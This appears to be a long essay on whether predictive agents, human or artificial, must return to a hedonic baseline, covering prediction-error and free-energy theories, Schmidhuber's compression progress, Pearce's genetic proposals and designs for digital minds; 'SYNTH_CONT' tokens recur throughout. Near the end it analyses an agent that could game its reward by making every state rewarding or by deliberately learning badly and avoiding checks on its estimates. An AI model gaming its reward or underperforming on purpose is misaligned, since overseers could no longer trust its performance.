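A trial in the 2014 scanner experiment took roughly 15 seconds. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, the effect of a win halves in about 1.4 trials, or about 20 seconds. Pleasure in a pay rise lasts longer than that, so people cannot adapt to their circumstances at the laboratory rate. Learning rates don't carry over from the laboratory to daily life either, since the same people learned three times as fast when the odds kept changing. They might reasonably revise their view of a racing car within minutes and their view of a career over several years.

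The tasks also leave out much of what happens when someone's life changes, such as how a pay rise affects the way an employee compares with her colleagues. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) added a partner to the gambling task in two studies with 40 and 44 people. Participants were less happy when the partner's gamble turned out badly, especially if they had made the choice themselves. Adding the partner's prediction errors to the equation raised the share of variation in happiness it explained from 33 to 37 per cent in one study and from 37 to 43 per cent in the other. Even someone who predicted her own rewards perfectly could therefore have her mood disturbed by what happens to other people.

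A laboratory task could at least test adaptation within a single session. Researchers could raise the average reward halfway through a long session, keep it higher for several hundred trials, and tell half the participants in advance. If feeling is the reward prediction error, happiness should rise and then return to its old level, and participants told in advance should feel much of their pleasure when they hear the news. If expected rewards still add something to happiness, it should settle above the old level. A control group without the increase would show how much of any decline was due to boredom.

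The main difficulty in studying adaptation over years is that anything that changes slowly looks constant during a 40-minute session. The effects of a marriage or a disability would be part of the baseline. Researchers could measure these effects by giving the same people the task repeatedly, before and after a major event, and checking whether the baseline moves and returns. Carrillo and colleagues found that, over two weeks, people's baselines in the two sessions correlated at 0.59 in the quiz and 0.46 in the puzzles, which might be precise enough to detect a large change in a large group. They found no significant correlation in the lottery, the task closest to the one from 2014.

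## Must every predictive agent return to baseline, however large it is?

Nobody has tracked a person's prediction errors for decades, but we can work out with arithmetic alone what some theories of feeling imply about the long run. A few of them imply that no agent can feel good on average forever, however large its brain or computer, while others imply that even a small agent can.

### A limit on total pleasure

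On Joffily and Coricelli's theory, valence is the rate at which free energy falls. Each month's valence is therefore the free energy at its start minus the free energy at its end. When we add up the months, everything in between cancels:

total valence = free energy at the start − free energy at the end

The woman who learned a new language started at 20 and finished at 1, and her monthly valences add up to 19. The total would have been the same if she had learned it all in a week. It would also have been the same if she had forgotten half of it and learned it again, because the bad feeling from forgetting would have exactly cancelled the good feeling from relearning.

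If free energy can't fall below 0, her total pleasure can never exceed 20, however long she stays. Her average is at most 0.2 a month over 100 months and 0.02 over 1,000, so her long-run average can't be above zero. This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's size or how well it learns, and it limits only pleasure. An agent whose free energy kept rising would feel bad on average for as long as that lasted, although an animal like that probably wouldn't live long.

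Joffily and Coricelli give each level of an agent's model its own free energy, but this only means each level has its own limit. An agent could get around these limits if its attention always moved to a level whose free energy was falling, so that it felt only the falls.

The argument works only if free energy has a lower limit, which depends on the agent's input. Free energy is never less than surprise, which is the negative logarithm of a probability. If the input consists of separate possibilities, such as letters, no probability is greater than 1, so surprise is never below 0. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the model gives a probability density, which can be greater than 1, so surprise can be negative. If the agent's errors are normally distributed and it knows their typical size, its average surprise drops by 2.3 every time they shrink tenfold, without limit. But to sustain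 a valence of 0.1 a month this way, its errors would have to shrink by almost a tenth every month, and after twenty years they would be 26 billion times smaller. No nerve or thermometer is that precise, so free energy does have a lower limit in real agents.

Chance in the world raises the floor. Text is a well-studied example, because researchers have trained many language models, which are programs that learn to predict it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a model's average surprise into a reducible part, which better prediction could remove, and an irreducible part. For recent web text they put the irreducible part at about 0.317 nats per byte, within a range from 0.26 to 0.33. (A nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural, and a byte is roughly one letter.)

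For computer code, the height of the floor depends on which formula researchers fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) gets a value near zero from one formula and a much larger value from another. It favours the lower value because a passage of 4,095 tokens, or word fragments, almost never repeats in the data, so what comes next looks fully determined. The choice of formula affects how much pleasure an agent could get from learning, but the pleasure runs out either way because prediction error can't fall below zero.

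### What an agent can expect by its own estimate

If feeling is the reward prediction error, a different argument applies, even before the agent has learned anything about its world. Suppose an employee thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of a 100-euro bonus. She expects 30 euros on average, so she will feel +70 if she gets the bonus and −30 if she doesn't. By her own estimate, her average feeling will be 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 0.

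The same is true of every coherent agent, meaning one whose forecast is the average of what it believes might happen. Daswani and Leike define both payout and good news as differences from the agent's own expectation, so the agent must expect both to be zero on average. Their proof for informed agents requires the agent to know its world because it concerns the true average, whereas this argument concerns the average the agent believes in.

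*Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general law for beliefs: the average of the probabilities an agent might hold after seeing some evidence must equal the probability it holds now. An agent that is sure tomorrow's news will make it more optimistic should be more optimistic today. The essay's example of people breaking this law is the accusers in witch trials, who treated both fleeing and staying as proof of a woman's guilt.

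The employee may still be pleasantly surprised. If her real chance of the bonus is 80 per cent, her average error is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 = +50. A colleague who knows the real chance can predict that the employee will be delighted, but the employee can't. Once she learns it, she expects 80 euros and her average error falls to zero. A coherent agent therefore can't plan a long run of pleasant surprises, though it can have one.

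The agent can plan to become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that an agent who updates her beliefs correctly must on average become more certain as she learns. Suppose a patient gives herself a 50 per cent chance of having an illness, and a test will move this to either 80 or 20 per cent. She can't predict which way her belief will move, and its average stays at 50 per cent. But her uncertainty, measured as the probability times one minus the probability, will fall from 0.25 to 0.16 whatever the result.

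A person who takes pleasure in falling uncertainty can therefore expect that pleasure, so the argument from her own beliefs doesn't work against theories based on free energy. The limit on total valence still applies to these theories, because her uncertainty about the illness can't fall below zero.

### The premises

Four premises together imply that an agent's feelings average out to neutral:

- Valence is the prediction error or its rate of change.
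- The expectation is a learned forecast.
- Learning succeeds.
- Gains and losses count equally.

If valence is not just the error or its change, a lasting reward can give lasting pleasure. For example, if an agent's valence is the error plus half of its expectation, faster learning brings it to that lasting pleasure sooner.

If the expectation is fixed, the error can stay positive forever. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that gets a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value estimate is 10. If its estimate is fixed at 5 instead, its error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = +0.5 at every step. If the reward doubles, the error rises to +1.5 and stays there. The error then depends on the level of reward, so fixing the expectation turns a change-based account into a level-based one. Fixing the expectation doesn't have this effect in Joffily and Coricelli's theory, where a constant gap between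 expectation and reality feels neutral however large it is.

Learning can fail because the agent can't represent the pattern in its rewards or because the pattern keeps changing. Its prediction errors may then stay biased in the same direction indefinitely.

If gains and losses count unequally, the agent's average feeling depends on how much its outcomes vary by chance. Suppose an agent knows that a fair coin flip will give it either 0 or 2. It expects 1, so its errors are +1 and −1. Its average feeling is −0.5 if losses count double and +0.5 if gains count double.

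The main accounts differ in which of these premises they accept. *Mastering uncertainty*, which explains why people enjoy video games, belongs with Carver and Scheier's theory. It proposes that players feel good when their errors fall faster than expected, so progress at the expected speed leaves them neutral.

| Account | Valence is the error or its change | Expectation is a learned forecast | Assumes learning succeeds | Gains and losses count equally | Average in a stable world, after learning |
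|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daswani and Leike | Yes | Yes | Only in the proof | Yes | Zero |
| Joffily and Coricelli | Yes | In part | No, a floor is enough | Yes | Zero |
| Carver and Scheier, *Mastering uncertainty* | Yes, relative to an expected rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zero |
| Fernandez Velasco and Loev | No, the expected change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zero |
| Rayo and Becker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The middle of the range, or the level best for the body |
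| Kőszegi and Rabin | In part | Yes | Yes | No | The pleasure of consumption, less a cost of uncertainty |
| Hesp and colleagues | No, confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Hilpert and colleagues | No | No | No | Does not arise | As good as the state the agent is in |

In Fernandez Velasco and Loev's theory, a person feels the rate at which she expects her errors to fall. If she forecasts correctly, this matches the actual rate, which can't stay above zero once there is nothing left to learn, so her feelings average zero.

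### A reward that keeps rising

An agent that learns by the error-correction rule can feel good for as long as its reward keeps rising. If the reward goes up by 1 at every step and the learning rate is 0.2, the prediction error settles at 5, where each rise adds 1 to the error and each correction removes 1. The agent's predictions never catch up with the reward because the rule doesn't account for trends.

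A slightly more capable agent also estimates how much the reward rises per step:

new trend = old trend + 0.01 × error

new expectation = old expectation + 0.2 × error + new trend

| Step | Error without a trend estimate | Error with a trend estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 3.74 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 2.61 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 5.00 | 0.16 |

By step 60, the agent that has learned the trend is close to neutral, although its reward is still rising at the same rate. An employee who has had the same raise every January for fifteen years may also feel close to neutral about the sixteenth.

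If the reward levels off at 60, the simpler agent's pleasure gradually fades. The other agent had predicted further rises, so its error is −0.85 at the next step and reaches about −3.7 eight steps later before it recovers.

The trend-tracking agent's errors sum to zero over the whole episode. Each error changes its trend estimate by a hundredth of the error, and the estimate starts at 0 and eventually returns to 0, so the positive and negative errors must cancel. The simpler agent's errors sum to 60 / 0.2 = 300. The agent with the better model of its world gets no net pleasure from a permanent increase of 60 in its reward.

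A reward schedule can also leave the trend learner with a lasting error. If each rise is 0.02 larger than the one before, the learner's error settles at 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 and stays there unless the learner is also made to estimate the acceleration. But a schedule can sustain an agent's error in this way only if rewards grow without limit.

If rewards have a maximum, the simple rule limits the sum of its errors, which always equals the change in expectation divided by the learning rate. With rewards between 0 and 100 and a learning rate of 0.2, the sum can't exceed 500, which is an average of 0.05 over 10,000 steps. This holds in any world with such rewards, even one that keeps changing. A very slow learner can still have positive errors for a long time, because at a learning rate of 0.001 the limit is 100,000.

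### What size changes

A larger agent usually forecasts better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 77 public language models and 98 smaller ones, and found that the reducible part of a model's surprise shrinks as a power of its size, with exponents from 0.19 to 0.31 in the public families. With an exponent of 0.25, multiplying a model's size by ten reduces this part to 56 per cent of its original value, and multiplying by ten thousand reduces it to 10 per cent. The irreducible part is the same for all the models.

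Better information can lower an agent's minimum prediction error when greater size can't. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides what a model can't predict into two parts. One part is due to facts the model hasn't been given, such as the result of a test that a doctor could still order. The other part has no settled answer, such as how a story ought to continue. More parameters and training data remove neither part, but extra context removes the part due to missing facts. A doctor with a better scanner may therefore have more to learn than a cleverer doctor without one.

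The line between chance and structure can depend on the agent. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a secret starting value, called a seed. An agent that has the seed can predict every digit a good generator produces, while the same output is pure noise to an agent with limited computing power and no seed.

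This matters most for agents that weigh gains and losses unequally. Suppose such a generator decides whether each coin flip gives 0 or 2. An agent that counts losses double averages −0.5 while it is guessing and 0 once it can predict every flip, so it benefits from knowing more. An agent that counts gains double averages +0.5 for as long as it is guessing, and the same knowledge would lower that average to 0.

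An agent with more computing power doesn't always have more to learn. In the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells changes by a few simple rules, producing recurring shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate every cell, but one with less has to learn about the shapes. Finzi and colleagues argue that the limited observer may extract more structure from the data than there is in the rules that produced it.

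In theories based on free energy, a larger agent mostly gets more pleasure early on and adapts faster. Suppose two agents both start with a free energy of 20. The smaller one can get down to 8 and halves the remaining distance every ten months. The larger one can get down to 2 and halves the remaining distance every two months. The larger agent's total pleasure is 18, compared with 12 for the smaller one. But it gets 9 of that in the first two months and less than 0.01 in the third year, when the smaller agent still gets about 1.3.

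Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, calculated how quickly learning slows down in a world whose rules never change. If the rules have a fixed number of unknown parameters, the avoidable part of an ideal learner's surprise is proportional to that number divided by the number of observations. The fall in surprise at each new observation is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the number of observations. On Joffily and Coricelli's theory, an agent with four times as much experience gets a sixteenth of the pleasure from each new observation.

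An agent that can learn a hundred times as many parameters gets a hundred times the pleasure at each stage, if its world has that many, but its pleasure still falls to a sixteenth when its experience quadruples. In some worlds no finite list of parameters is enough, and the amount to be learned may grow with, for example, the square root of experience. Pleasure then falls to an eighth over the same interval, and still goes to zero eventually. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns.

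### A world too rich to learn completely

If the world always has something new to learn, an agent never finishes adapting to it. On Joffily and Coricelli's theory, this doesn't let the agent avoid returning to baseline, because each new thing has to raise free energy, which feels bad, before learning can lower it.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a theory of curiosity on which new material has no such cost. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward at each step is the number of bits it has just saved:

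reward = bits the history needed under the old model − bits the same history needs under the new model

On this theory, a predictable world and a random one are both boring. An agent in the dark soon runs out of things to compress, and it can't compress white noise at all. In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded agents for prediction error itself, but such an agent could collect rewards from noise forever, so in 1991 he began to reward improvement in prediction instead.

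The formula applies both models to the same history, so the arrival of difficult new material doesn't count as a loss. Suppose a listener hears 100 notes a month, in a new style each month. She needs 3 bits to encode a note at first and 2 bits once she knows the style.

| | Joffily and Coricelli, per note | Schmidhuber, for the stored notes |
|---|---|---|
| A new style begins | −1 | 0 |
| She learns the style | +1 | +100 |
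| Average over many months | 0 | +100 a month |

Her average stays positive as long as new styles keep coming and she remembers the old ones. The agent and the music are the same in both columns. The theories differ only on whether being confused by a new style is unpleasant enough to cancel the pleasure of understanding it.

If the styles stop changing, her compression reward fades too, though more slowly. Her improvements get smaller, but this is partly offset because each one saves bits over a longer history. In the world with a fixed number of parameters, four times the experience cuts the reward to a quarter, not a sixteenth. The average reward still approaches zero, even though the total grows without limit.

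Limited memory could also end the process. If the listener has to forget an old style to make room for a new one, her old notes take more bits to store again, which cancels the saving unless she discards those notes too. Schmidhuber doesn't think storage is a problem within a human lifetime. By his estimate, half of the brain's capacity could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a long life, enough for a reasonably sharp film. An agent that lived forever, however, would eventually fill any fixed amount of storage.

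An agent's size matters more in this kind of theory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from the fact that an agent is part of its world and so always smaller than it. They define a quantity called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it by learning from its past. They prove that an agent that tries to maximise interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning, and that the highest interactivity it can reach is limited by its capacity and rises with it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes similar tests for whether a simulated world is rich enough. More capacity should always keep helping, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

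In practice, size was not enough to keep an agent learning. Lewandowski and colleagues tested neural networks that observed only their own actions, so the networks had to keep producing behaviour they could not yet predict but could learn to. Simple linear networks kept producing such behaviour, and deeper linear ones reached much higher levels of it. Nonlinear networks, the usual kind, soon collapsed into behaviour with no predictable structure.

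Interactivity is a measure of learning, and Lewandowski and colleagues don't suggest that it feels like anything. If valence did follow interactivity, a larger agent could have a permanently higher average valence than a smaller one. But on Joffily and Coricelli's theory, valence would average zero over the same endless learning, so an agent that never stops learning need not keep feeling good.

The evidence that people enjoy compression progress is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber taught himself to juggle after the age of 25 and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He suggests asking people to rate their enjoyment as they learn sequences of events, to see whether it peaks when they are improving fastest and vanishes when they can predict everything. To distinguish his theory from Joffily and Coricelli's, researchers would also need ratings from the moment each new sequence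 begins. People who start a new crossword every morning seem to enjoy solving it more than they dislike being stuck, although they may want to do it without enjoying it.

Schmidhuber's theory also allows for pleasures unrelated to learning. He treats a hot bath on a cold day as an external reward, separate from curiosity. He also distinguishes beauty from interest. A drawing is beautiful to someone who can encode it in few bits, and interesting only while she is still finding shorter ways to encode it. It remains just as beautiful after she loses interest in it.

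### Returning to a pleasant baseline

All the arguments for a return to baseline concern the average error or the average change in error. The mathematics of prediction doesn't determine how an agent feels when that average is zero. Suppose, for example, that an agent's feeling equals its error plus 3, and its errors stay between −2 and +2. The agent adapts to every change in its circumstances but never has an unpleasant moment, because its feeling stays between 1 and 5.

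Even without a constant, an agent whose feelings average zero can feel good most of the time. Suppose each day brings a reward of 10 with 90 per cent probability and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows this expects 9, so it feels +1 on nine days out of ten and −9 on the tenth. If surveyed on a random day, it would usually report feeling good. This might account for some of the people who report more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, but only if their bad moments are much more intense than their good ones. It would not explain a baseline that is above neutral when feelings are weighted by intensity.

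## 1995 to 2026: proposals to remove adaptation and keep feeling

David Pearce, a British philosopher, proposed in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people use genetic engineering to raise their baselines. Their feelings would still rise and fall with events, but even the low points would be pleasant. A simple model of this is an agent whose feeling equals its prediction error plus 3.

Pearce compares adaptation to a thermostat. After a lottery win or a drug disturbs mood, negative feedback in the brain pulls it back towards a level that depends largely on genes. Taking a euphoric drug is like carrying an electric heater into a room with a thermostat. The central heating turns itself down, and when the heater is removed the room is colder than before. Changing the genes would instead change the level to which mood returns.

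Pearce's early evidence was thin. In the early 1950s, doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid, and after a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy. Pearce reports that they did not develop a tolerance to this effect, but they were also recovering from a dangerous disease, and he describes no comparison group. He also points to rats with electrodes in their reward circuits, which press a lever for days without seeming to tire of it. Animals can want something without liking it, so those rats may not have been enjoying themselves.

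The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has objected that emotion is a compass, and that "a compass that is perpetually stuck on north is worthless". Pearce answers in *Life in the Far North*, an essay from his own research organisation, BLTC, that only differences in feeling guide behaviour. If two jobs give a worker errors of +1 and −1, adding 3 turns them into feelings of 4 and 2, and she still prefers the first job by the same margin. Feelings also guide severely depressed people, who never feel well but find some days less terrible than others. David Hume's *Dialogues* of 1779 contain a similar idea, that animals could feel thirst as a drop in pleasure instead of as pain.

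Adding a constant to every error preserves the differences between feelings only if none of the results exceeds the top of the scale. Suppose errors run from −2 to +2 and no feeling can exceed 5. Adding 3 gives feelings from 1 to 5, which fit. Adding 4 makes errors of +1 and +2 both feel like 5, so the worker can't tell a good job from an excellent one. Pearce therefore also wants to extend the scale upwards, but nobody has estimated what demands that would place on a brain.

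In a talk on his website, HedWeb, David Pearce argues for changing genes and not just circumstances because, he claims, social reform and economic growth can't lift people above a genetic ceiling. The blogger reductholism, in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, objects that Pearce conflates the process of returning to a baseline with the level of that baseline. Pearce's case against social reform depends on the process being strong, while his case for genetic engineering depends on genes fixing the level. The evidence for both is weaker than he needs. For instance, winners of large Swedish lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives a decade later, through a change in circumstances alone.

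According to reductholism, adaptation also has to continue after the baseline has moved, to preserve the differences that guide behaviour. This is true only if the agent's range of feeling is too narrow, or its resolution too coarse, for all the rewards it might meet. An agent that feels its reward plus 3 never adapts, but a reward of 10 still feels better to it than a reward of 8.

### People with a high baseline

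Some people already have unusually high baselines. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview with William Joy for the thirtieth anniversary of the manifesto of the same name, Pearce recommends studying these people for hidden drawbacks and names Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her.

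A woman came to her doctors' attention at 66, when she needed no painkiller stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. They found her talkative, happy and optimistic. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She carries a rare deletion next to the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also carries a common variant that weakens the enzyme. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four controls.

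Her case is evidence that someone can be free of anxiety and low mood into old age and still bring up two children and stay fit and active. It is incomplete evidence for Pearce's design, because a zero on a depression questionnaire means she has no symptoms, not that she feels intense pleasure. Habib and colleagues also did not follow her feelings from day to day, so nobody knows how much they vary with events or how fast they fade.

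She also lacks information that Pearce's design is supposed to keep. She often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed the burn, and she felt no pain from severe arthritis in her hip. In Pearce's design, she would let go of a hot pan because touching it would feel much less good than not touching it. She also has memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. Her insensitivity to pain and her cheerfulness may have the same cause, and if so, this route to a high baseline is dangerous.

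Robert Cummins's surveys include less extreme cases. According to reductholism, Cummins found baselines between 71 and 90 on a 0-to-100 scale, with each person's wellbeing moving within a band about 18 to 20 points wide. People at the upper end still have better and worse days, but a 20-point band around 90 reaches the top of the scale, so ratings can't show whether their feelings could go higher.

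Changing a single gene is unlikely to do for everyone what Cameron's deletion seems to have done for her. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2026), a successor to the manifesto, says that thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little to wellbeing, and that the common variants researchers can measure explain only 5 to 10 per cent of the differences between people. It warns that changing these variants could have side effects nobody can yet predict.

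### Minds without boredom or tolerance

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft of a chapter published in 2021, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that a suitably built artificial system could be conscious. They point out that natural selection did not shape human pleasure to make people happy. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance gradually reduce the delight of repeated pleasures or lasting good conditions. They suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds, making intense pleasure sustainable.

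They also think evolution made pain stronger than pleasure. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal can gain it nearly as many. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Doing this in a new mind would take fewer resources than operating on a living person's brain and would not risk destroying an existing personality.

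Pearce disagrees about which minds could benefit. He believes that unified experience depends on quantum states in the brain that ordinary digital computers can't reproduce, so he thinks digital minds can't feel pleasure. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. If he is wrong, his project would have to include digital minds that can feel pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom do not say which part of a mind the designer should change. Boredom and tolerance differ from a rising expectation, so an agent could lack both and still have prediction errors that shrink to zero. There are at least six ways to interfere with that process.

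The table applies them to an agent with a learning rate of 0.2, whose reward rises from 0 to 10 and stays there, and shows the values after a thousand steps. The second column is the signal the designer wants the agent to feel. The other columns are quantities that different theories identify with feeling.

| Design | Intended feeling | Reward prediction error | Fall in free energy | Estimated value |
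|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expectation frozen at 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning rate cut to 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Constant of 3 added to feeling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Error plus half the expectation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Learns from error, feels reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| New goals without end | Above 0 | Above 0 while it underestimates them | 0 on average | Depends on the goals |

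### Stopping the updating

The simplest design freezes the expectation. Daswani and Leike describe an agent of this kind that is happy at every step of its life. Its value estimate is the same in every situation and lies below what it would get if it received the worst possible reward for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, its happiness is

reward + 0.9 × estimate − estimate = reward − 0.1 × estimate

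If the worst reward is 0 and the estimate is −10, a reward of 0 gives a happiness of +1 and a reward of 10 gives +11, so the agent's happiness is never negative.

The agent also takes no sensible actions, as they point out. It gives the same value to standing beside food and standing in a fire, so it has no reason to move from one to the other. Letting the estimates differ while keeping them all very low would give it reasons to act, but would not guarantee positive happiness. If the agent moved from a place it valued at −11 to one it valued at −30 and got no reward on the way, its happiness would be 0 − 27 + 11 = −16.

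Freezing an agent's estimates does less damage if they already rank the options correctly. In Daswani and Leike's example of a world with two places, the slightly optimistic agent moves to the second place and receives a reward of 2 at every step. If it never updates its estimates, its happiness there stays close to 2. But if the second place began to give a reward of −1, the agent would still rate staying above leaving, so it would remain there. Its happiness would stay at about −1, because freezing prevents adaptation to bad conditions as well as good ones.

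To get lasting pleasure from a frozen expectation, a designer has to freeze it while it is still below the reward. Once an agent has learned to expect its reward of 10, its error is zero, and freezing the expectation then keeps the error at zero until the reward changes.

The theories disagree about how a permanent pessimist would feel, meaning an agent that takes every situation to be worse than the worst it could actually meet. If feeling is the reward prediction error, the agent is always happy, because outcomes are always better than it predicts. If feeling is the rate at which free energy falls, the agent feels neutral, because the gap between prediction and outcome never changes. If feeling is how good the agent takes its situation to be, it feels dreadful.

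### Slowing it down

A designer could let the agent learn slowly. With a learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.2, each error is 0.98 times the one before, so the error takes about 34 steps to halve instead of three. Starting from an error of 10, the errors add up to 10 / 0.02 = 500 instead of 50. If feeling is the error, the same improvement in reward gives ten times as much total pleasure.

A loss gives ten times as much displeasure, so a later fall back to 0 cancels the whole gain. The same happens if the good period is cut short. After 50 steps, the expectation has reached 6.4 and the errors sum to 318. If the reward then disappears, the later errors sum to −318. Slow learning benefits only an agent whose rewards mostly rise and rarely fall back.

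The agent also becomes slow to detect changes. Suppose the reward switches between 0 and 10 every 20 steps. With a learning rate of 0.2, the agent's expectation almost reaches the new reward before the next switch. With a rate of 0.02, it only drifts between about 4 and 6, so it predicts the next reward poorly. If the agent must also predict later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, its error takes almost 350 steps to halve at the lower rate.

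Slowing the updating has the opposite effect if feeling is estimated value. The reward is 10 from the first step, but the agent's estimate takes 34 steps to reach 5, so its pleasure is delayed. On Joffily and Coricelli's theory, the total pleasure of getting used to the new reward is the same as before, but it is spread over more steps, so the agent's valence just after the jump is about +2 instead of +18.

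### Where to put the constant

Pearce's own design adds a constant, and its effect depends on where it is added. Adding 3 to every reward has no effect on feeling in the long run, because the agent learns to expect the extra 3. Adding 3 to the error that the agent learns from doesn't work either. The expectation rises until it is 3 too high, and the true error of −3 then cancels the constant. The agent ends up feeling neutral and overestimating every reward. If it forecasts its whole future with a discount factor of 0.9, it overestimates the value of each situation by 30.

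The constant of 3 lasts only if the agent learns from the plain error and the 3 is added afterwards, when the feeling is computed from that error. Learning and choice are then unchanged, and nothing is lost if the range is wide enough. But because the agent behaves the same with or without the constant, its behaviour can't show that the constant is there, which makes it hard to say whether the agent feels any better.

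### Mixing level with error, or separating them

An agent that feels its error plus half its expectation keeps half of its first pleasure and learns as well as before, but it also keeps half of its first displeasure. If the reward falls permanently from 0 to −10, an ordinary agent's error returns to zero, while this agent's feeling settles at −5. If a designer included the expectation only when it was positive, the agent would adapt completely to misfortune and only partly to good fortune. However, once it had adapted, its feelings would no longer distinguish a mild lasting harm from a severe one.

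Full separation goes further by having the agent learn from the error but feel something else, such as the reward itself. A temporal-difference learner already uses separate signals, value estimates to choose actions and errors to correct those estimates. If it feels the value estimate, the designer doesn't have to remove anything, because an agent in good conditions feels good for as long as it expects them to continue.

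It is more doubtful whether a newly added signal would be a feeling. Suppose the designer copies each reward into a register that has no effect on the agent's learning, choices, attention or reports. There is little reason to call the number in that register a feeling. Connecting the register to some of these processes gives better grounds for calling the number a feeling, but may also change how the agent behaves.

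Animals may already have such a division. *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer, 2013) argues that pleasure covers two distinct neurobiological systems. This could explain why philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is excited engagement in an activity or contentment when it is complete. A designer might let the excitement fade and keep the contentment, but on Sizer's account the two systems interact, so changing one would probably affect the other.

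### New goals without end

The remaining design leaves adaptation alone and keeps giving the agent something new to adapt to. Gershman worked out a version in December 2025, for agents that choose their own goals. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1. An agent that chose goals by their value alone would pick the easiest one and repeat it for ever, so Gershman has it choose by expected prediction error:

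expected prediction error = average of (first error + discount factor × second error + discount factor² × third error + …)

Suppose an agent is three moves from a goal, the discount factor is 0.9 and the task ends at the goal. The agent's value estimates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the way and 0.6 at the goal, and it doesn't revise them during the calculation.

| Position | Error | Discounted error |
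|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.070 |
| After one move | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.135 |
| After two moves | 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.032 |
| Goal | 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.40 | 0.292 |

The last column adds up to 0.529. Each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and the sum is simply

expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

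Here the true value of the start is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the agent's estimate is 0.2, so the difference is 0.529. Once the agent has learned the correct value, the difference is zero and the goal no longer attracts it. An impossible goal has a true value of zero, so it can't attract the agent either. The agent therefore prefers reachable goals whose value it underestimates.

Gershman argues that such an agent can't cheat by treating every state as rewarding. If every state gave a reward of 1, the true value of each would be 10. The agent would soon estimate it at 10, and its expected prediction error would then be zero, so it would gain only while it was learning.

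He also offers a mixture, because even an agent with perfect estimates may prefer better states to worse ones:

weight × true value + (1 − weight) × expected prediction error

With a weight of 0.25, a fully learned goal keeps a quarter of its value. But the mixture weakens the protection against cheating, because an agent that made everything rewarding would get 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 forever, much more than it could get from a legitimate goal worth 0.729.

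If the weight on plain value is low, an agent can also gain by learning badly on purpose. Gershman replies that slow learning reduces the value an agent achieves, but that loss isn't always enough to deter it. Suppose a fast learner achieves 0.729 and estimates 0.7, while a slow one achieves 0.6 and estimates 0.2. The expected prediction error is 0.029 for the fast learner and 0.4 for the slow one, so learning fast is better only if the weight on plain value is above about 0.74. Gershman suggests that people may differ in this weight, and so in how prone they are to self-deception.

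Another problem with the design is that a coherent agent can't expect its own forecasts to be too low. To choose goals by expected error, one part of the agent must estimate how far another part's forecasts are too low, without correcting them. People may do something like this. A woman who has taken up several hobbies knows that she always improves faster than she expects, yet each new one looks hopeless at first. If her first impressions came to match her record, new hobbies would stop giving her positive errors.

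Pursuing positive errors can also make an agent avoid learning the truth. If its estimate is too high, finding this out produces a negative error, so the agent does better by not checking. Gershman connects this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

If feeling is the reward prediction error, the agent would feel good while learning to reach each new goal and feel little once it knew how. It would be lively but never content, moving on from each goal as soon as it had mastered it. Gershman doesn't claim that his agent would feel anything, and he has not yet turned the theory into a working algorithm.

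### What makes a signal a feeling

Several designs produce a number that looks like pleasure, but no theory in the table identifies that number with feeling. Whether these designs work depends on what makes a signal count as valence.

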